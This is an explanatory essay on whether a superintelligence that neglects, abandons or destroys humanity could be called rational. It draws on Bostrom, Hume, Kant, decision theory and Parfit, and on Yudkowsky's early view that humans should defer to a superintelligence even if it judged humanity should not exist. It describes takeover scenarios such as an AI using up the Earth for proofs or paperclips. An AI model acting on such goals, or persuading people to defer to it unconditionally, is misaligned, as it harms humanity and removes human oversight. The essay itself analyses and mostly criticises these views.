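# Could a superintelligence that neglects or abandons humans be called rational or super-intelligent?

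## What is being asked when such behaviour is called rational

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how to judge one that did nothing for humanity or abandoned it. Some hold that nobody could call this a mistake, because a mind so far above the human level would know better than any human what is worth doing. Others reply that cleverness, rationality and goodness are separate, and that a mind could be as clever as possible without being good.

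Part of the difficulty is the word "rational". Someone who asks whether it was rational for the superintelligence to leave may be asking whether leaving was a clever way to achieve its goals, whether those goals were worth having, or whether leaving was morally right. These questions can have different answers for the same act. A well-planned burglary, for example, is intelligent and perhaps rational given the burglar's goals, but it is still morally wrong.

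The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" at almost everything, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among the things it must be better at. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. A corporation can achieve things no individual can, but it does not qualify either, because it is not integrated enough to count as a single intellect.

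Wisdom is the difficult item on that list. If it includes knowing which aims are worth pursuing, then a mind with worthless aims is not superintelligent by definition, which settles the dispute by stipulation. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) avoided this by using "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He preferred this narrow sense because it bears most directly on what a system would do. A system that fails every moral test can still have great influence on the world, whether or not we call it superintelligent.

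### Goals, and two senses of "rational"

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to a final goal. Someone who takes a dull job to pay for a sailing boat wants the wage instrumentally, and probably wants to sail for its own sake. If the job turns out not to pay, they will no longer want it, but no similar discovery would obviously end their wish to sail. Bostrom's deliberately odd examples of final goals for an artificial agent include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi forever. "Wanting" here means that the goal steers the agent's decisions, and it need not involve any feeling.

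Instrumental rationality is the choice of effective means to one's final goals, whatever they are. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the case of a person who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. People can be instrumentally irrational without any false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the philosopher John Broome's example of a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the window is his only way out, but sits singing on the sill until the flames reach him. In another of its examples, a woman who wants a gin and tonic mixes the tonic with petrol, which she takes for gin. Her attitudes fit together, but she has got a fact wrong. A superintelligence would presumably make few errors of either sort.

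Substantive rationality means having final goals that there is good reason to have, though some philosophers doubt that goals can be judged this way at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreement with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. On a desire-based theory, an agent's reasons come from what the agent wants, so he ought to press the button. On a value-based theory, reasons come from what is valuable independently of anyone's wants, so he presumably ought not to, even though pressing it would cohere with everything else in his mind.

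Better knowledge would have saved the woman with the petrol, but the madman is not mistaken about buttons or bombs, so making him far more intelligent would correct no such error. Greater intelligence could help him only if it led him to see that nuclear war is not worth wanting, and if he then cared that it is not.

Benevolence means having the welfare of others among one's final goals. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, "AGI" its human-level forerunner), Jean-Paul Van Belle (2026) imagines a spectrum of superintelligences, from altruists that work for human happiness to egoists that seek pleasure, power or resources for themselves. Indifference means giving human welfare no weight among one's final goals. It differs from hostility, which means wanting people to fare badly.

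Benevolence also differs from usefulness. An agent that cares only about the decimals of pi might serve people faithfully as long as this got it more decimals. Bostrom observed that if it came to expect more decimals from destroying the human species, it would change its conduct at once, even though its goal had stayed the same.

### Neglect, abandonment and destruction

Humans could fare badly under a superintelligence in ways that call for different judgements. A superintelligence neglects people if it stays within reach but does not help them. They are then no worse off than before it existed, but Bostrom expected a superintelligence with advanced technology to be able to eliminate disease and poverty, so the loss may still be enormous. An example of neglect is a person dying of an illness that a superintelligence nearby could have cured.

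Abandonment, in which the agent leaves, can do more damage than neglect if people have come to rely on it. Bostrom thought that humans could hand many investigations and decisions over to a superintelligence. A society that had done so for a generation might no longer remember how to take them back.

A superintelligence could destroy people as a side effect, without leaving Earth or wishing them harm. It would use the Earth, or the matter in it, for its own goal, and people would lose what they need to live. The best-known example is in Bostrom's early paper, where a superintelligence turns first the Earth and then parts of space into facilities for making paperclips.

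In ordinary speech, "neglect" and "abandon" imply blame. A parent who walks past a hungry child neglects it, but whether a passing stranger does depends on what strangers owe to children. Whether a superintelligence would owe humans anything is also a moral question, and the choice of word does not settle it. The terms can also be used neutrally, to describe what happens to people without implying that anyone has wronged them.

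### The superior-judgement argument

The case for trusting the greater mind, even when it turns away from humanity, is easiest to assess in steps.

1. A superintelligence is better than any human at every cognitive task.
2. Working out what ought to be done is a cognitive task.
3. So its judgement of what ought to be done is better than any human's.
4. It does what it judges ought to be done.
5. So what it does is right.

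Steps 2 and 3 have respectable support, including from people who reject the conclusion. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", meaning to the extent that ethical questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) draws the same inference from the definition of superintelligence. Ethical reasoning is a domain of interest, so a mind that greatly exceeds humans in such domains must be able to reason about ethics far better than they do. The paper treats whether the mind would then revise its own goal as a separate question.

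A practical rule follows from step 3. According to the *Principle of epistemic deference*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, that refers to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a superintelligence's beliefs are likelier to be true than human ones, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. Because this rule concerns beliefs, it would support asking a superintelligence what is right and accepting the answer if there were grounds to think it honest. It does not justify inferring that whatever the superintelligence does is right, because an agent's conduct reveals its moral beliefs only if it acts on them.

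Shang Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, comes closer to asserting the whole argument. Lu starts from a definition of artificial superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and infers that it would reason morally, hold to its moral intentions and reflect on its own moral outlook better than any human can. People's moral judgements shift with the wording of a problem, and people often see what they ought to do and then do something else. Lu argues that a superintelligence could correct for such biases. It could also derive every decision from a single utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, so that no lesser aim would override its moral intention. If objective moral facts exist, Lu finds it reasonable to believe that superintelligences are much more likely than humans to discover them, and also more likely to act on them.

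Lu does not recommend relying on this. Such a mind might have goals alien to human ones (Lu's examples include propagating intelligence and stabilising the galaxy), and pursuing them might endanger human existence.

The inference still has a gap. A mind that beats every human at every task, including moral reasoning, could still lack the goal of doing what is right. A single utility function would keep lesser aims from overriding the main one, but that is just as true of a utility function that counts only paperclips. Lu limits the wider framework to AI systems that have come to have moral intentions of their own. Step 4 is nearly true by definition for those systems, but it still needs an argument for superintelligence in general.

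The main replies attack different steps.

- Some deny step 1 where morality is concerned, since an agent might plan superbly and yet lack whatever faculty the full understanding of moral facts requires, a possibility that Bostrom left open.
- Those who reject moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, can deny step 2, because on their view there may be no answer of that kind to work out.
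- Defenders of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, deny that step 4 holds of every superintelligence.
- Others grant all four steps and deny that step 5 follows, because judgement can be better than any human's and still be wrong.

The last reply matters more than it may seem, because step 3 only compares the superintelligence with humans, while step 5 says it could never be mistaken in leaving them behind. Even the best diagnostician in the world sometimes misses a tumour. A defender can make the weaker claim that the superintelligence's choice is more likely to be right than a human's would have been. That may be enough for someone deciding whom to trust, but it doesn't establish step 5.

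The argument nonetheless depends mostly on step 4. Its defenders can appeal to moral internalism, the view that whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby motivated, or has reason, to do it. Designers might instead try to build an AI for which the step holds. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) discusses Bostrom's proposal for an AI whose goal is to do whatever is morally right. If the AI thinks it sufficiently probable that no suitable non-relative truths about moral rightness exist, it pursues a substitute goal or shuts itself down. This fallback covers the possibility that step 2 is false, and designers would not need to install the main goal if intelligence alone produced it. Installing it may be hard. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence*, an essay that favours machines "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman", lists as one of two big problems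 how to tell the machines what they are looking for with enough clarity and precision.

Van Belle assumes no correlation between intelligence, sentience and morality. He rates eight candidate principles for the ethics of superintelligent beings and has low confidence in the principle that moral qualities grow with sentience, partly because power corrupts and partly because such systems might become powerful without becoming more conscious. He says the ratings are subjective and that no empirical evidence supports the list.

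Even if the superior-judgement argument is sound, it gives people little reason to expect that a superintelligence would treat them well. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) breaks down the hope that smarter AIs will be more moral into its premises, one of which is that the true moral claims are good for humans if AIs apply them. That premise may be false. A powerful utilitarian AI, which aims at the greatest total of pleasure, could conclude that humans take up too much space and energy and that replacing them with AIs would produce more pleasure. The superior-judgement argument concludes that what a superintelligence does is right, which doesn't imply that it is kind to us. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists the forecast of kindness separately as "Superintelligence is Benevolence", which extrapolates from the observation that humans became less violent as they advanced.

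### An agent that wants proofs

A small calculation makes it easier to see where intelligence enters a choice and where goals do. Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

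EU(action) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

On the standard account, an instrumentally rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. A rational choice can still turn out badly, because its rationality depends on the expected utility at the time of choosing.

Imagine a superintelligence that values mathematical proofs and may also value human welfare. Its utility is the number of proofs plus *w* times human welfare, where *w* is the weight it gives to people. It has three options, which I illustrate with invented figures. It can care for humans, which takes a twentieth of its resources, so it expects 95 proofs instead of 100, and human welfare is 10. It can leave the Earth intact and work elsewhere, in which case welfare is 4. There is then a one-in-a-thousand chance that the people left behind will interfere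 and it will prove nothing, so it expects 0.999 × 100 = 99.9 proofs. Or it can use up the Earth as raw material, which yields 100 proofs and welfare of 0.

| Option | Proofs | Welfare | Utility at *w* = 0 | Utility at *w* = 0.5 | Utility at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care for humans | 95 | 10 | 95 | 100 | **105** |
| Leave the Earth intact | 99.9 | 4 | 99.9 | **101.9** | 103.9 |
| Use up the Earth | 100 | 0 | **100** | 100 | 100 |

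With *w* = 0 the agent uses up the Earth, with *w* = 0.5 it leaves, and with *w* = 1 it stays and cares for people. Leaving scores higher than using up the Earth when 99.9 + 4*w* exceeds 100, or when *w* is above 0.025. Staying to care for people scores higher than leaving when 95 + 10*w* exceeds 99.9 + 4*w*, or when *w* is above 4.9/6 (about 0.82).

In all three cases, the agent makes the same predictions, does the same arithmetic and chooses the best means to what it wants, so all three choices are intelligent and instrumentally rational. An agent with *w* = 0 that stayed to look after people would be making an instrumental mistake. The figures in the table don't show whether there is good reason to have a weight of *w* = 0, or whether acting on it is right.

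Superb moral reasoning would not change the choice by itself either. The agent with *w* = 0 could work out, as well as any agent could, that a good agent would have *w* = 1, and could use this to predict what people will do. Its own weight stays at 0 unless something in it turns the judgement into a goal, and step 4 has to supply that link between judgement and goal.

In this example, the agent that abandons humanity gives people some weight. A weight of 0.025 is enough for it to spare the Earth, but it cares for people only if the weight is more than thirty times as large, and between those two values it abandons them. An indifferent agent (*w* = 0) destroys the Earth because doing so gains it a tenth of a proof. A hostile agent with *w* = −1 would also destroy it, since care, abandonment and destruction then score 85, 95.9 and 100 respectively. An observer who saw only the destruction could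 not tell whether the agent hated people or gave them no weight.

More skill would change the figures in the table but not *w*, and it could lead an agent either to leave or to stay. Suppose the agent became ten times better at finding proofs under every option while human welfare stayed the same. The agent with *w* = 1 would then get 960 from caring and 1,003 from leaving, so it would leave. Suppose instead that more skill let the agent care for humans while giving up only half a proof rather than five. Caring would then score higher than leaving at any weight above about 0.07, so the agent with *w* = 0.5, which used to leave, would stay.

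## 1739 to 2011: whether an aim can be irrational

An agent can give human welfare zero weight without making any error of prediction or arithmetic. If it is making an error, the error is in the weight itself. Philosophers were arguing about whether an aim can itself be an error more than two centuries before anyone wrote about superintelligence, and much of what people now say on that question goes back to David Hume or Immanuel Kant.

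### Hume on what reason can do

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued against the common opinion that people are virtuous only so far as reason governs their passions, by which he meant desires as well as emotions. He thought people use reason in two ways, to trace relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and to learn from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt or go to market, and without some such desire, knowing the total would not lead him to act. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another does not lead people to act if they care about neither.

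Hume concluded that reason alone can never make anyone act, then argued that it can never hold anyone back either. As G. J. Mattey explains in a commentary on the passage, only a contrary impulse could cancel an impulse to act, and reason produces no impulses. So whatever opposes a passion must be something other than reason. Hume's remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions" comes from this discussion.

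Hume also argued that a passion cannot be true or false because, unlike a belief, it does not represent the world as being a certain way. Being angry, he said, is a condition a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. He allowed that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. But he held that the fault then lies in the judgement. Someone who longs for a fruit, for example, will stop longing for it once they learn that it tastes bad.

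It follows, Hume wrote, that someone who would choose "the destruction of the whole world" over a scratch on their own finger is not going against reason. In his next, less famous example, he said the same of extreme generosity, such as choosing one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

If a superintelligence ignored humanity but had true beliefs and chose effective means to its ends, Hume would have no grounds for calling it irrational, though he could still call it bad. Later in the *Treatise* he traced moral judgements to the approval or disapproval people feel when they consider a character without regard to their own interest. Humans could sincerely condemn the superintelligence on that basis, even if it had no such feelings.

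Hume's idea of calm desires also helps explain why people might expect a reasoning machine to be kind. He thought some desires, including benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Someone who quietly thinks a problem over and then helps may believe that the thinking led them to help. On Hume's account, the benevolence was already there as an instinct, and a mind without it could think just as quietly and not help.

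The argument about truth is the weaker one. Anger at a colleague is about him, and it seems to involve seeing him as having done something wrong, which may be false. If wanting something likewise involves seeing it as worth having, then a want can be mistaken too. The argument about impulses does not depend on whether wants can be mistaken, but it concerns what moves people, and a goal that reason cannot change might still be a bad one to have.

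### Kant and the man who will not help

Hume's account makes morality depend on feelings that humans happen to have. Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), thought that a moral law could not rest on such a basis because it must hold with absolute necessity. He wrote that the rule against lying is "not valid for men alone" but binds other rational beings too, so its basis must lie in pure reason, not human nature. On this view, morality would bind a superintelligence for the same reason it binds a human being.

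Kant did not confuse this with skill. He observed that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good, so far as each achieves its purpose. Instructions of that sort apply only to people who have the purpose. What he called the categorical imperative applies whatever one wants, and its best-known version says to act only on a maxim that one could also will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts. The test goes as follows:

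1. State the maxim: what the person means to do, in what circumstances and why.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone acts on it, as though by a law of nature.
3. Ask whether such a world is possible. If it isn't, the maxim is wrong.
4. If it is possible, ask whether a rational being could will it. If not, the maxim is still wrong.

In Kant's example, a man who borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep fails at the third step. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could get a loan by making one. A man who neglects his talents for an easy life passes the third step, because Kant grants that a world of idle people could exist. He fails at the fourth because, Kant says, a rational being necessarily wants its abilities developed, since they are useful for all sorts of purposes.

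Kant's last example describes neglect almost exactly. A prosperous man sees others in hardship that he could easily relieve, and asks what it has to do with him. He will take nothing from them, but he won't help them either. Kant concedes that the human race could survive if this attitude became a universal law. But he argues that the man cannot will such a law, because he will sometimes need other people's love and sympathy, and he would have deprived himself of any hope of getting them.

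That reasoning depends on the man needing help one day. Henry Sidgwick objected in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a strong man might well think he would gain more from general selfishness than from general kindness. A superintelligence would have much more reason to think so. Barbara Herman, defending Kant in a 1984 essay on mutual aid, answered that no human being can guarantee that they will never need others. Perhaps a superintelligence could not guarantee it either, because it might meet or build a still greater mind, and a law that let greater minds ignore lesser ones would let that mind ignore it. But the duty to help would then depend on how likely such a mind was to appear, and Kant wanted a duty that held however unlikely that was.

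Kant had a better argument in another version of the categorical imperative, which requires treating rational nature, in oneself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. When he applies this to the man who will not help, he says that leaving people alone is not enough, and that one must also try to further their ends as far as one can. This applies even if the helper will never need anything in return. But the argument still has to show that an agent that values its own ends is committed to valuing those of others. Hume's followers see no contradiction in an agent that values only its own.

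Kant would say that a superintelligence wholly indifferent to people was acting wrongly, and that its practical reason had failed, however well it planned. He would be less severe on one that cured diseases but declined to do more, because he thought the duty to help leaves some freedom about whom to help and how much. Kant understood the will as the capacity to act on one's idea of a law. A machine without a will could not wrong people, so neither judgment would apply to it.

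Kant also describes a being in which reason infallibly determines the will, so that it chooses only what reason recognises as good. This being would always do what it judged it ought to do, as the superior-judgement argument requires. But that is because Kant includes choosing well in what it means for reason to govern a will completely.

### What consistency requires

In the twentieth century, "rational choice" gained an exact mathematical meaning closer to Hume's view than to Kant's. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent choosing between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Textbooks now usually present their conditions on the agent's preferences as four axioms.

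- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it ranks level with B.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and otherwise C, to one that gives B with the same probability, and otherwise C.

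They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived both an agent's utilities and the probabilities it implicitly assigns from conditions on its preferences among acts, without assuming the probabilities at the start. One of his conditions is the sure-thing principle: someone who would prefer one act if it rained, and would also prefer it if it stayed dry, should prefer it without knowing the weather.

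The usual argument for transitive preferences is that an agent without them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A and pays a penny to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has what it started with and is three pence poorer. The agent could accept this criticism whatever else it wanted, as long as it also wanted money.

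The axioms do not exclude any final goal, however, as we can show by reversing a set of preferences. Suppose a mind prefers human flourishing to the status quo, and the status quo to human extinction. We can set its utility at 1 for flourishing and 0 for extinction. If it is indifferent between the status quo and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of flourishing and a 30 per cent chance of extinction, its utility for the status quo is 0.7.

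A mind with every preference reversed gives extinction a utility of 1, flourishing 0 and the present state 0.3. The same gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so this mind is also indifferent between the gamble and the present state. Its preferences still satisfy transitivity, continuity and independence, because reversing all the preferences turns every case of an axiom into another case of the same axiom. So for any perfectly consistent mind that prefers human flourishing, there could be an equally consistent one that prefers human extinction.

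An agent with circular preferences could deny that they are circular by saying that having A when the alternative was B is a different outcome from having A when the alternative was C. An agent that drew enough such distinctions could never violate transitivity. John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that the axioms therefore have force only if some differences between outcomes are irrational to care about. This helps the case that an aim can be irrational, because deciding which differences those are means judging what an agent cares about, which Hume had said reason could not do.

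### The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about a difference of that kind. The man cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and equally about all parts of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds what happens to him in the normal way. When planning ahead, though, he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. The blog post *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) reproduces the central part of the passage.

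So he books a painful operation for next Tuesday to avoid a much less painful one on Wednesday. Parfit removes every mistake that Hume could have pointed to. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. His preferences can also satisfy all the axioms, as long as a pain on Tuesday counts as a different outcome from the same pain on Wednesday.

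Parfit nevertheless calls the man irrational. The man's only reason for choosing the worse pain is that it will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit says this is no reason. In the same pages, Parfit describes another man, who cares greatly about everyone within a mile of him and very little about anyone further away. A superintelligence that looked after people while it was on Earth but lost interest once it had travelled far enough would resemble this second man, and Parfit could make the same complaint about it.

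The complaint is about drawing an arbitrary line within something one already cares about, so it applies less easily to an agent that never cared about people. The paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's superintelligence that wants only paperclips, does not care about anyone's welfare, so it draws no such line. To find fault with it, Parfit needs the stronger claim that suffering gives every agent a reason to prevent it, whatever the agent wants.

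It is also not always obvious which lines are arbitrary. Many people would rather learn that they had ten hours of pain yesterday than expect one hour of it tomorrow, although this means preferring a life with more pain. Several philosophers think this preference is reasonable or even required. Others disagree, and some deny that one can assess it as rational or irrational.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argues for a claim close to the stronger one. He argues against desire-based theories, some of which count only the desires a person would have after careful and well-informed thought. He imagines someone who, after such thought, has no desire to avoid a period of future agony. On these theories, this person might have no reason to avoid it. Parfit finds that incredible and concludes that the theories are false.

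The person in Parfit's example ignores his own agony, whereas a superintelligence that neglects humans ignores other people's. Parfit thought that others' suffering also gives us reasons, but that when one act would be best for everyone and another best for oneself, we often have sufficient reason to do either. So even if he is right, an agent that abandoned people for its own welfare might not be irrational, though it might well be acting wrongly. Bostrom later used both Hume's argument and Parfit's example to defend the orthogonality thesis.

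### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She is a constructivist about reasons: she thinks an agent's reasons depend on what follows from the agent's own values. Andrea Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her definition, on which something is a reason for an agent if the judgement that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons. If I think I must get to Rome at once and a plane is the only way, then my own judgements imply that I have a reason to board the plane. On this view, a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued torturing people for fun above everything else would have conclusive reason to torture them.

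Street's defence relies on imagining the Tuesday case in detail. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who disagrees with her, describes the defence in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In Parfit's version, the man's preferences change at midnight, so his earlier self arranges the agony and his Tuesday self tries to get out of it. Street points out that the two selves are in conflict, almost as if a different person took over the body once a week. So she imagines a man called Indy, whose attitude never changes. On Tuesdays Indy still feels pain but is detached from it, like a monk who has learned not to mind hot coals. He plans accordingly, and he doesn't seem very irrational.

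Chappell answers that this is because Indy does not really suffer on Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he no longer minded pain. So his preferences may depend on the change in his experience rather than on the day. To separate the two, Chappell proposes a choice. Indy can have a machine give him the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday, or he can wait until Wednesday and suffer only moderately. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

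This is a good reply to the example of Indy, but it does not refute Street's general view. She could say that someone who chose the machine on Tuesday would be extremely strange but would still have reason to do it. Chappell can answer only with the strong impression that the choice is crazy. Most people share that impression, but the two sides disagree about whether it is correct.

Selim Berker's *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy class, sets out a problem for Street's view that does not depend on the Tuesday example. Suppose I judge that *you* must get to Rome, and a plane is the only way. I would then think you have a reason to board it, but my judgement about you could be wrong, and you may have no such reason. Why, then, should my judgement about myself be enough to give me a reason? Berker thinks Street needs a substantive claim about reasons here, although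 she says she is only analysing what it is to value something.

Street's view is less comforting than Parfit's when applied to a superintelligence. Guardo quotes her as saying that similarities in people's reasons depend on "the existence of a shared human nature", which a superintelligence might not have. If nothing it valued led to caring about humans, on her view it would have no reason to look after them, however well it reasoned. People would still have good reason, by their own values, to try to stop it.

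On the Kantian alternative, every possible standpoint includes some moral commitment. Guardo reports that Christine Korsgaard defends a view of this kind, and that Street thinks no moral judgement is part of every standpoint. If Korsgaard's argument worked, even a coherent Caligula would have reason to stop, and a coherent superintelligence would have reason not to neglect or abandon humans.

### Whether "right" could mean what the most capable agent chooses

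The superior-judgement argument treats a superintelligence as a very good judge of what is right. Someone could make the much stronger claim that "right" means, by definition, "what the most capable agent chooses". It would then be a contradiction to say that a superintelligence was wrong to abandon people.

To test this, imagine two equally capable superintelligences, one that wants living things to flourish and one that wants mathematical proofs. The one that wants proofs chooses to use up the Earth as raw material for computers, and the other chooses to prevent it. By the definition, both choices are right.

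A defender could say that the act is right *for* one agent and wrong *for* the other. But "right for the agent that wants proofs" then means only that this agent chose it, which gives nobody else a reason to accept the choice. Or the defender could insist that only the single most capable agent counts. In that case nothing is right or wrong while the two are equally capable, and if the one that wants proofs gains a little extra memory, using up the Earth becomes right.

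The defender could also deny that two such agents are possible, perhaps because great intelligence always leads to the same goals. That may be true, but it is a claim about minds that needs evidence or argument. The consistency axioms do not support it, since an agent with exactly reversed preferences satisfies them too.

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same problem arises even if there is only one superintelligence. Does it choose an act because the act is right, or is the act right because the superintelligence chooses it?

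If a superintelligence chooses an act because the act is right, then the act was right before the choice, and "right" means something other than "chosen by the superintelligence". Its choice might be excellent evidence about what is right, but it could be mistaken. If the act is right only because the superintelligence chooses it, then the superintelligence had no moral reason to choose that act over any other, and torturing everyone would have been right if it had chosen to do that.

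This second answer also undermines the reason for deferring to the superintelligence, which was that it is much better than people at working out what ought to be done. If nothing is right until it chooses, it has nothing to work out, and its intelligence gives it no advantage in making that choice.

Some definitions of "right" in terms of an ideal judge are much more careful than this. The best known is Roderick Firth's, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), which says roughly that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine everything that anyone goes through. It is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. Firth left moral facts out of its knowledge because a definition of "right" that relied on them would be circular.

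A superintelligence might come close to Firth's observer in knowledge, imagination and consistency, but its capability would not make it impartial. Firth counted an observer as disinterested only if it had no desires that favoured a particular person, place or thing as such, so an agent that wanted proofs of its *own* would not qualify.

The paperclip maximiser might pass this part of the test. It wants as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them or where, and it need not love or hate anyone. But it would fail the requirement to be otherwise normal, because a normal person who vividly imagined human extinction would not approve of it for the sake of paperclips. Firth's definition thus relies, as Hume's account did, on something like ordinary human feeling.

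Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers might meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently to the same act. This is a milder form of the problem of the two rival superintelligences, because observers with the same knowledge, no favourites and normal feelings have much less to disagree about than agents that share only their capability. Firth's observer only has to react to acts, while a superintelligence also performs them, so a superintelligence that met all his conditions could disapprove of abandoning humanity and still do it.

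## 1996 to 2002: the belief that a superintelligence would find out what is right

From 1996 until late 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky held a form of the superior-judgement argument. He believed that a superintelligence would work out what is right better than any human could and would then do it, and that it could not judge an act wrong and still do it. He is now among the best-known people warning that a superintelligence could kill everyone.

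While Yudkowsky held this view, he defended it in messages to the Extropians list, an email discussion group for people who hoped that technology would take humans beyond their biological limits. In 2008 he looked back on it in a series of essays. He wrote in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he did not trust his own reconstruction of the old argument. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he added that people who had been present had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events. Where the essays and the messages differ, the messages are the better guide to what he believed at the time.

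Yudkowsky recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that the belief began when someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, and said that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought that claim was obviously false, because he had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking hard, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In that puzzle, two people each gain by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.) So superintelligence seemed to him to imply "supermorality".

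The chimpanzee is a fair example of a mind too limited for some moral thinking. But it doesn't show whether intelligence is enough to make a mind act morally, since a person can understand the Prisoner's Dilemma perfectly and still betray their partner.

In November 1996, aged 17, Yudkowsky announced a web page that offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He took the word from the writer Vernor Vinge, who used it for the point at which minds smarter than ours arrive and people can no longer predict the future from the past. Yudkowsky began his *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999, updated 2000) by asking what humanity's place in the cosmos is, and answered that our role is to become or create our successors. He argued from a forecast that enhanced minds would build better minds, which would build better ones still,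 and that the process would probably begin within his readers' lifetimes. Even if the forecast is right, it only describes what will happen. Calling that outcome humanity's role implies that people ought to help bring it about, which needs a separate argument.

### Ethical superintelligences that might kill everyone

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message of September 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been sure that "the Powers will be ethical", using "Powers" to mean superintelligences. He had assumed that ethical superintelligences would let him survive and turn him into one of them. By then he was still sure that they would be ethical, but no longer sure that they would spare anyone. He thought they might take people apart for spare atoms simply because it was efficient, even if people were no threat to them.

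Three months later Yudkowsky wrote that his prediction had made him happy until he admitted to himself that he had no idea what "ethical" meant. He said he had really predicted beings with purposes he could not foresee and no reason not to flatten anything in their way. He had also predicted that people would approve of this if they were intelligent enough.

Yudkowsky accepted that the right act might be terrible for humans. In March 1999 he called our treatment by the Powers a "fifty-fifty coinflip". He still thought this chance was about ten times greater than that of all other happy outcomes combined, because he expected humanity to destroy itself if it waited. In the same message he suggested that the Powers might keep a "suboptimal humanity" alive because killing it could frighten other species away from their own Singularity. In that case, he said, he would kill himself to free up his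 share of the resources, unless even his death might scare those species off. That October he put the chance of human survival between 10 and 60 per cent and said he didn't know.

In December 1999 Kate Riley, another member of the list, asked how anyone would know when such a machine was mistaken. If it decided that the human race should not exist, would Yudkowsky fight it, or assume that it must be right because it was smarter? He answered that he would willingly lay down his life for the greatest good. If he fought the Power and somehow won, he argued, his own mind would expand over trillions of years until he was intelligent enough to see that the Power should have won. He would then kill himself and reinstate it, so fighting would only have wasted time.

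This reasoning works only if all minds reach the same conclusions as they grow, whatever they cared about at the start. A Yudkowsky who still loved people after a trillion years would not bring back the machine that had tried to kill them. Yudkowsky answered Riley's first question by saying that anything a human had the remotest chance of outthinking would not count as a Power. By this definition, a Power could still make mistakes, though humans could not detect them.

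### The cancellation argument

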